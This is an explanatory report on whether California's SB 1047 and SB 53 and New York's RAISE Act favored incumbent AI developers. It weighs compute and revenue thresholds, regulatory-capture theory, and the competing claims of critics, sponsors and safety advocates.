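# Whether frontier AI safety bills favored incumbent developers: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

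## The three bills and what it means for a law to favor incumbents

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York's passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the other two became law. All three put duties on the companies that build such models, to prevent catastrophes such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Opponents said that the bills served the largest AI companies, which could easily afford to comply, and that startups would suffer. That charge combines claims about who had to comply, what it cost them and what the large companies were trying to achieve, and each claim needs different evidence.

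### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

AI models like those behind chatbots acquire their abilities through training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. All three bills set a compute threshold, above which the law applies, at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that, though the bills word the definition differently.

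A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform 10^26 operations. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full speed, which real clusters don't sustain. SB 1047 also counted only training runs that cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

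*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in state bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Compute is a practical threshold because a company can calculate how much a planned training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. But compute tracks a model's size and cost closely and its danger only roughly.

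The incumbents in this dispute are the companies that had already trained a frontier model and were selling AI at scale when a bill was under debate.

### How each bill fared

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Assembly passed the last version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The bill would have required developers of very large models, and operators of the computing clusters that train them, to put safeguards in place against mass-casualty harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and his stated reasons differed somewhat from those of opponents in the startup world. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a bill "focusing only on the most expensive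 and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but his main complaint about the bill's threshold was that it left out small models.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, and the final version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did too. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill was introduced on 7 January 2025 and first passed the Senate on 28 May, 37 to 0. The Assembly then added the transparency duties that became the core of the law and passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September. The Senate accepted the changes the next day, 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according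 to *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The Legislature's findings, included in the full text on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state the aim of alerting the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The heaviest duties accordingly fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

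New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The act is meant to make the largest developers write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, and report incidents to the state. In a statement that day, its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass an agreed chapter amendment, New York's term for a follow-up law that changes a bill after the governor signs it. She wanted the change because the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her memorandum (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).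 She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version closely follows California's law, with some differences such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Ways a law can favor the firms already in a market

The most direct way a law can favor incumbents is to keep rivals out. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which founded the modern economic study of regulation, proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell steadily even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates. The nearest equivalent in AI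 is a license to train or release a powerful model, which OpenAI openly advocated in 2023, according to CSIS.

A law can also leave the market open and make it more expensive for some firms than for others. Stigler's article supplies an example here too. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana capped the payload of a truck at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Economists call the general strategy raising rivals' costs, after Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They consider a dominant firm facing a fringe of small competitors, and a measure (a product standard, for instance) that raises costs for everyone. When the small firms' marginal cost goes up, they produce less at any given price, so the market price rises. The dominant firm comes out ahead if that price rise exceeds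 the increase in its own average cost. Written out, the condition is

ΔA / ΔM < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

where ΔA is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔM the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, m the dominant firm's market share, and d and s measure how strongly buyers and small producers respond to price. Take a dominant firm with half the market, with d at 1 and s at 2. The right-hand side is then one half, so a rule that adds a dollar to the small firms' marginal cost pays the dominant firm as long as it adds less than fifty cents to its own. With 90 percent of the market the figure falls to about seventeen cents, since there is little rival output left to displace.

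If the law exempts small firms, ΔM is zero and the strategy fails, because only the dominant firm pays. That is why so much of the argument over these bills is about thresholds. The cost of a safety framework (a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) is mostly fixed. It does not grow with each customer, so it would not raise prices through the mechanism above. But Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average cost can push some small firms out and persuade others not to enter. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs any company $1 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $10 million.

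A law can favor incumbents without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's reading of Stigler, in which he points out that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favor large firms. His example is drug approval, because established companies can handle the expense far better than small innovators can.

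Finally, a law can give incumbents something they want. The simplest benefit is cash, but Stigler explains that industries with political power seldom ask for it because new entrants would come to share it. Three other benefits are more relevant to AI. A legal shield makes a company that follows the rules safer in court. Under preemption, a federal law overrides a patchwork of state ones. A seal of approval calms the public and heads off harsher rules. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, described this last benefit in 1892 when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission, he wrote, "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal.

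Regulation sometimes favors small firms over large ones. Stigler found that under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for startups fits this pattern.

### Favorable effect and capture

People who say that a bill favored incumbents often mean that incumbents got the bill written for them, which is a stronger claim. The usual term is regulatory capture, which means steering law or regulators toward the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Stigler is the standard authority for the idea, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in his article. Stigler argued that an industry normally obtains its own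 regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought government only rarely thrusts regulation on an unwilling industry. In a later note, he also held that one should deduce the real purpose of a law from its actual effects.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". It also cites a 1987 study by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, which found that workplace safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and concluded that regulation had become a predatory device. The finding may be right even if the conclusion is wrong, because a rule made in good faith can also weigh more heavily on small firms.

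Carpenter and Moss ask for three things from anyone who alleges capture:

1. a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a benefit to the industry nor a motive is enough to meet this standard. Scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Much of the evidence about AI companies has the same weakness. An executive calls for regulation and a commentator notes what the company stands to gain, but evidence of causation is missing.

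New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", since it requires agreement on what the public interest is, and notes that its own authors doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they found the industry's role hard to prove. The definition is even harder to apply to the AI bills, because people who disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous will disagree about where the public interest lies. The narrower question of whether a bill's effect favored incumbents can mostly be settled by looking at statutes and costs.

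Bruce Yandle's 1983 *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives another reason why intent is hard to determine. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this with a parable about laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for the day. The Baptists provide the public justification for laws that serve both groups.

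In the parable, a law can have both sincere advocates and a profiteer, and the profiteer's presence does not make the advocates insincere or the law bad. The California State Senate's *Artificial intelligence models*, the floor analysis of SB 53, names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, and they fill the role of the Baptists. Whether the bill also had bootleggers is an empirical question. A bootlegger would be a company that supported the bill and also profited from it. The parable's bootlegger profits because the bars shut while he keeps selling. An AI company could profit in a similar way from a duty that it already fulfils and its rivals do not. Salop and Scheffman described this possibility when they wrote that a mandatory standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

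### Compared with what?

Even a narrow claim about effects needs a baseline, and the participants in this dispute have used different ones. Suppose an early draft of a law would have cost an incumbent $20 million a year and a small rival $1 million, while the final law costs the incumbent $2 million and the rival nothing. Compared with no law, the incumbent has lost $2 million a year and become slightly less competitive with its rival. Compared with the draft, it has saved $18 million. One side can say that only the incumbent pays and the other that the incumbent benefited, and both calculations are correct. If the rival's revenue is only $5 million, its $1 million saving may matter more to it than the $18 million does to the incumbent.

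Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture by comparing a rule with its alternatives. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed. They suspect that firms find it easier to agree on this than on entry barriers, which help some firms at the expense of others. An incumbent that opposes a bill may therefore be pursuing its private interest as much as one that supports it. Carpenter and Moss caution, however, that deregulation by elected legislatures is less likely to count as capture than the same change made quietly inside an agency.

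SB 53 and the RAISE Act both had stricter versions that can serve as a baseline. CSIS found that, among the state bills it studied, the most demanding failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. But a draft is a fair baseline only if it had some chance of passing. A company that helps soften a bill that would have failed anyway gains nothing, and may even help a law pass. SB 1047 is different because it never took effect, so its effects are hypothetical, and the firms that wanted no law got that outcome.

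The charge of favoring incumbents therefore comes down to questions that each bill's text and history can answer, at least in part:

- Did the bill bind only incumbents, or also companies trying to catch up with them?
- Could costs reach startups that the bill exempted, for example through the models they build on?
- Did it require more of the large labs than they were already doing?
- How large was the cost of compliance relative to a company's size?
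- Did it give incumbents a shield, preemption or some other benefit that smaller rivals lacked?
- Which incumbents supported or opposed it, and did the text move in their direction afterward?

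## Three positions on who gained from the bills

The charge that AI safety rules serve the largest AI companies predates the three bills. It began as a response to a proposal from one of those companies, and critics later applied it to state bills that worked quite differently.

### From the licensing proposal to Sacks's post

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee (transcript in Hendrix 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (Cheddar, *ChatGPT’s chief testifies before Congress*). He also wanted developers to test models before releasing them (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

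Licensing keeps unlicensed rivals out of the market. It also invites suspicion because the officials who judge applications must learn what a safe model looks like, most likely from the companies that already make such models.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied Yandle's parable to the AI companies. He cast as bootleggers the chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman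 and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. LeCun and Andreessen also had commercial interests, since Meta released open-weight models and a16z invested in AI startups.

None of the three state bills created a license. Even so, Ng, LeCun and a16z all opposed SB 1047 when it reached the legislature in 2024. Opponents argued that it could concentrate AI in a few rich companies (Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Altman's tone had changed by May 2025. In his first congressional testimony since the 2023 hearing, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI (Fortune 2025). By then, the charge that regulation favored incumbents was aimed mainly at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

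The dispute peaked two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy head, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that AI systems show a kind of awareness of their situation that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he called "inherently very scary". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) summarized his argument as a claim that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

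Sacks's short post made claims about both motive and effect, with little room to argue for either. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, read its core claim as being that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic. The post also followed a federal dispute over state AI laws. That summer the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Anthropic had opposed the ban.

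In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks also warned that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", like the state motor vehicle offices, and would make companies queue for testing and approval and handicap the US against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). This objection applies most directly to an agency that approves models before release, which is closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than to SB 53.

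### The case that the bills protected incumbents

The people who hold this position don't all argue it the same way. Assembled from its best parts, the case runs as follows.

1. Most of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's money.
2. The largest labs already do most of what the bills require, so the rules add little to their costs.
3. The thresholds that exempt small companies will not stay where they are.
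4. Rules on the developers of open-weight models hurt the startups that build on those models.
5. At least one large lab lobbied for the rules.
6. Therefore the bills protected incumbents, and at least some incumbents wanted them to.

Jess Miers, legal counsel at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, wrote that SB 1047 demanded "substantial upfront investment in compliance and monitoring infrastructure" long before developers could know whether their products were viable. An established lab can pay this fixed cost out of revenue, while a newcomer has to spend investors' money on a model that may fail. The group's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* added that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability before doing the testing that could show whether it did. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.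 Legislators dropped the provision in August 2024, but until then it threatened a founder without a legal department far more than a company with one.

Lawfare summarized an objection by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier to the RAISE Act's penalties. The attorney general could sue for between $10 million and $30 million, which Frazier thought might be too little to deter large companies and too much for small ones.

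The evidence that large labs already comply comes from supporters of the bills. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, said in 2024 that most companies were already doing safety testing. To a critic, requirements that large labs already meet are the kind of mandatory standard that Salop and Scheffman warned about.

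All of this would matter little if the exemptions worked, so the critics have to show that they are incomplete or temporary. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) pointed to the first version of SB 1047, which also covered models that performed similarly to those above the compute threshold. As training methods improve, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations might take far fewer operations a few years later, so the law could have covered a startup's cheaper model. Wiener removed that clause and added the $100 million cost condition, but the Heritage Foundation considered the changes insufficient. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman, "They could move the threshold up or down."

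A later post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helps this argument. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reproduced the December 2026 post in translation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always presented SB 53 as only a start, and that its passage had let the company push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He offered this as evidence of good faith, but someone who distrusts the thresholds would see it as evidence that the first law opens the way for stricter ones. Stricter laws need not lower the thresholds, though, and the critics' argument depends on the thresholds falling or startups growing past them.

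The argument about open-weight models avoids this difficulty because it could hold even if no startup ever crossed a threshold. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, and the original developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom the Chamber of Progress quoted, argued that under SB 1047 open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". A developer facing that liability, such as Meta, might stop releasing its best models. Startups that had built on them for free would then have to pay closed labs for access, and those labs would also lose a competitor. In an open letter, a16z wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and that this would also harm investment and small businesses. The Heritage Foundation gave a similar account of OpenAI, describing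 it as a boundary-pushing startup when it published parts of GPT-2 that later closed its models and became in effect a subsidiary of Microsoft.

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, raised a related concern with Goldman. He was sympathetic to SB 1047's aim of making developers accountable, but noted that the bill might also cover public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers that train models.

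The Chamber of Progress also argued that SB 1047 penalized startups because it held original frontier models to stricter standards than derivative models, which it said large companies favor. It was describing startups that train new frontier models while large companies adapt them, whereas a16z was describing startups that adapt models someone else has trained. Both kinds of startup exist, and a law can affect them in opposite ways, so "harm to startups" in this debate can mean harm to either.

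The claim that incumbents lobbied for the bills turns an argument about the bills' effects into one about regulatory capture. The Heritage Foundation saw "the hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many state AI bills, working through trade associations and newly funded nonprofits. Sacks named Anthropic. Amodei has acknowledged that the company proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and that one of its drafts contributed to the bill.

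Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, worried that AI companies could capture their regulator after the bill became law. The mid-2024 version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government, funded by fees from AI companies. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball called capture of such an agency "quite likely" because the companies would be paying its staff. This could happen even if no company had wanted the bill. One reader, unusually for a supporter of SB 1047, replied that he already expected regulatory capture and thought it acceptable in exchange for reducing catastrophic risk.

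### The case that the bills burdened only incumbents

The sponsors replied that their opponents had mischaracterized the bills. Senator Wiener promised that smaller startups would remain "free to innovate without any new burdens". Assembly Member Alex Bores, who championed the RAISE Act with Senator Gounardes, aimed its testing and reporting duties at the largest model providers, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Anthropic's executives added arguments to the sponsors' case.

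1. The bills put their main duties on companies that only a very large budget or revenue could bring within scope.
2. A cost that only the largest companies pay improves the relative position of everyone else.
3. Even for those companies the duties are light, so a growing company has little to fear from reaching the threshold.
4. Frontier labs sell to startups and would lose by harming them.
5. Most of the large companies opposed the bills or tried to soften them, which companies expecting protection would not do.
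6. Therefore the bills burdened incumbents and spared, or even helped, their smaller rivals.

Wiener told a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator that California's attorney general could sue under SB 1047 only if three conditions were met. A developer had to have spent more than $100 million on training a model, it had to have failed to evaluate the model's safety or take steps against catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe had to have followed. A startup that had never spent $100 million on a training run would not meet the first condition. Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill". In his California State Senate press release on SB 53, he emphasized that companies could redact their safety documents to protect intellectual property and that the bill created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

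Responding to Sacks on X, Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared SB 53's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. A label costs the manufacturer little and helps every customer, and the customers for frontier models include startups. He also wanted to avoid the reactive, restrictive regulation that he thought nuclear power had received. On this reasoning, without a modest law now, an accident may lead to a harsh one, which would be much harder on small companies. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He would have preferred a single federal standard, and said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. In another reply,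 quoted by Gizmodo, he said that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied without naming him in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempted any company with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups. The exemption covers the law's heavier duties, but a few lighter ones apply to smaller frontier developers. He also argued that harming startups would be against Anthropic's own interest, since the company worked with tens of thousands of them and "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and startups were among its most important customers.

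The appeal to self-interest is strongest for startups that build products on other companies' models. It is less reassuring to a startup that wants to train a model to compete with Claude, because Anthropic could value startups as customers and still be glad to have fewer competitors. To reassure would-be competitors, the sponsors have to rely on the thresholds.

In August 2026 Amodei went further, claiming that Anthropic deliberately shapes its proposals to slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reported that he cited exemptions based on revenue or training costs, and rules that apply only to the most capable models. Amodei granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this on the computing power needed to train and run the models. If he is right, the market would be concentrated with or without these bills, and regulation did not cause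 the dominance of the labs that critics point to.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation but did not deny that large companies find compliance easier. Kahn's example was San Francisco, where big chains probably have an easier time following the many restaurant rules, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, since restaurant rules apply to small restaurants too. Kahn accepted that regulation may burden small companies but denied that the burden determines which companies survive.

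Even if the duties only formalize what labs already do, the bills could still serve a purpose and burden labs. Hendrycks argued in 2024 that they would make existing practices more permanent. The testing then rested on Biden's executive order, which a later president could rescind, as Trump did in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo. It also removes a lab's option of dropping a safety practice when a competitor pulls ahead, which burdens the lab even if its budget doesn't change when the law takes effect.

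The sponsors' allies mainly cited the large companies' behavior as evidence that SB 1047 did not favor them. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, which Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account of the campaign, described as amusing given the claim that it was the companies' Trojan horse. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* argued that suspicion of Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was at least reasonable, because licensing might help established players. SB 1047, however, relied on liability, and "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". An article in The Nation in late August 2024 also dismissed the talk of corporate capture and described an extraordinary lobbying effort against the bill.

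Some observers of SB 53 have a concern that doesn't fit neatly with either side. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they fear a regulatory cliff that leads companies to keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. A small company would then have an advantage for as long as it stayed small. Whether this would seriously deter growth depends on how heavy the duties above those thresholds are.

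### The case that incumbents gained by weakening the bills

A third group, which includes safety advocates, journalists and politicians to the left of Wiener, wants stronger regulation and thinks that the large companies prevented it. Some of them use the word "capture" as readily as Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published under the heading "Regulatory capture", called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks expects Anthropic to get rules that are too strict for its rivals, while Noah's side expects the large labs to get rules that are too lax for themselves.

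1. Legislators drafted, and twice passed, bills that would have made large labs do things they did not want to do.
2. Large companies, their trade groups and their investors spent money and influence on stopping or softening those bills.
3. The texts that became law had moved in the companies' direction.
4. What remained costs a large company almost nothing.
5. A weak law takes up political room that a strong one could have filled.
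6. Therefore incumbents gained from the bills, compared with the laws the public could otherwise have had.

As evidence that the stricter texts could have become law, the group can point out that legislators passed both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and that the obstacle in each case was a governor. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said Newsom "buckled under industry pressure" when he vetoed SB 1047, and called SB 53 that bill's watered-down successor.

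In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that SB 1047 in its original form never had a chance of becoming law, because all the large companies loathed it and almost no such bill could survive unless at least one of them was neutral. His account of SB 53 partly supports the critics, because it implies that a large company had the power to weaken the bill. He said the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one large company other than Anthropic would stay neutral. He and the critics still differ over whether a stronger text could have become law without that company's consent.

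The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that no major AI company supported SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it strongly, while others let trade associations speak for them or asked for the bill to be weakened further. In New York, Transformer found that one industry campaign group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in 2025. Wiener's allies take this spending as a sign that the bills would have hurt incumbents, while the critics see it as how the incumbents avoided being hurt.

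They see the change in when companies must warn the state as the most telling. The RAISE Act as first passed would have required companies to alert regulators to dangerous events before anyone came to harm. San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's politicians agreed to replace this with wording from California's law, under which companies file a report only after an incident has caused deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The change took 12 lines of text. California had made the same change to SB 53 in the weeks before it passed, which in the newspaper's view turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". California's amendments also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and let companies redact trade secrets, according to the newspaper's *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower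 protections*.

Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running against Wiener for Congress, said of the lower fine of $1 million in April 2026 that AI companies "spend that much money every 20 minutes", New India Abroad reported. That is about $26 billion a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which SB 53's heavier duties apply, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. At Anthropic's October 2025 rate of $7 billion a year, it is 75 minutes of revenue, and the original $10 million fine would have been half a day's. The critics conclude that neither fine would worry the largest labs much, though the larger one would have hurt the smaller companies in scope.

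Chakrabarti called the outcome "a win-win for Scott Wiener and the AI lobby" because Wiener could say he was regulating AI while the companies carried on almost unchecked. Olney used the same reasoning when he advised the railroad president. Chakrabarti also said that a large political fund backing Wiener was the companies' reward to him, a claim that served Chakrabarti's own campaign.

The critics argue that weak laws crowd out strong ones, and cite the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, which would have overridden both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it read like the company's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns" and might prevent stronger rules later. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, saw a company trying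 to write its own laws. Amodei replies that weak laws lead to strong ones, and cites the bills that followed SB 53 in other states as proof. He thinks Anthropic played a key part in Illinois, whose law he considers the strongest in the country. Sacks's side could cite the same history as evidence that the burden is growing, while the sponsors could cite it as evidence that they started carefully.

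### Where the three positions part

The sponsors and the safety advocates may both be right, since they compare the bills to different baselines. Sacks's side and the sponsors are harder to reconcile because they disagree about whether the bills cost smaller companies anything. Sacks's side and the safety advocates agree that large labs pursue their own interest through these bills, but they have opposite expectations about how that interest changed the text. Who gained may also differ from bill to bill, since SB 1047 had a liability provision that SB 53 lacked and the RAISE Act changed after it passed.

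The table sets out what each position leads one to expect on the points where evidence could tell them apart.

| Point in dispute | If the bills protected incumbents | If they burdened only incumbents | If incumbents gained by weakening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Companies trying to catch up as well, at once or as thresholds fall | For the main duties, only companies with very large budgets or revenues | Mainly incumbents, as the sponsors intended |
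| Costs to startups below the thresholds | Substantial, chiefly through the loss of open-weight models | Negligible, with some benefit from better information | Of little importance either way |
| Duties beyond the large labs' existing practice | Few, so incumbents comply almost for free | Few new tasks, but labs can no longer abandon them | Many in the early texts, few in the final ones |
| Cost of compliance | Heavy relative to a small company's budget | Modest for every company that has to pay | Trivial for a large lab, fines included |
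| Positions of the large companies | Support from those that expected to gain | Opposition from most of them | Opposition first, then acceptance of a softer text |
| Changes to the text | Too small to remove the burden on rivals | Concessions that mostly helped startups and open-weight developers | Concessions that mostly helped the large labs |

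## Who the thresholds covered and who they exempted

The three positions differ first on who had to comply. The bill texts settle most of that question, but the scope rules changed between versions. SB 53 had three different scope rules in the summer of 2025 alone, and New York replaced the RAISE Act's rule before the act took effect.

### The rule in each version

In the table, compute cost means the price of a training run at market rates for cloud computing. A foundation model is one trained on broad data for general use and adaptable to many tasks.

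| Version | Models within scope | Companies within scope | Who could move the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for over $10 million | Whoever did that training or fine-tuning | A state agency from 2027, for compute only; dollar amounts follow inflation |
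| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | All foundation models of a covered company | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with over 10^26 operations | The attorney general, from 2027 |
| SB 53, after the 16 July hearing | As on 8 July | As on 8 July, if yearly revenue is over $100 million | The attorney general, from 2027 |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | Foundation models trained with over 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | Lighter duties: every frontier developer. Heavier duties: those with over $500 million in revenue, affiliates included | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
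| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Developers with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | The legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | As in SB 53 as enacted | As in SB 53 as enacted, except universities doing research | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 |

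SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. Daniel Jeffries worried that officials could move the threshold, and he was partly right. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have reset the compute threshold, but the statute fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. A startup's $20 million training run would have stayed exempt even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a tenth.

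The dollar test would also have eased over time as computing got cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a developer could have run nearly 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching the dollar threshold. The two laws that passed have no cost test in their current form, so the same fall in price could bring more developers under them, because a company could cross the compute threshold with half the money.

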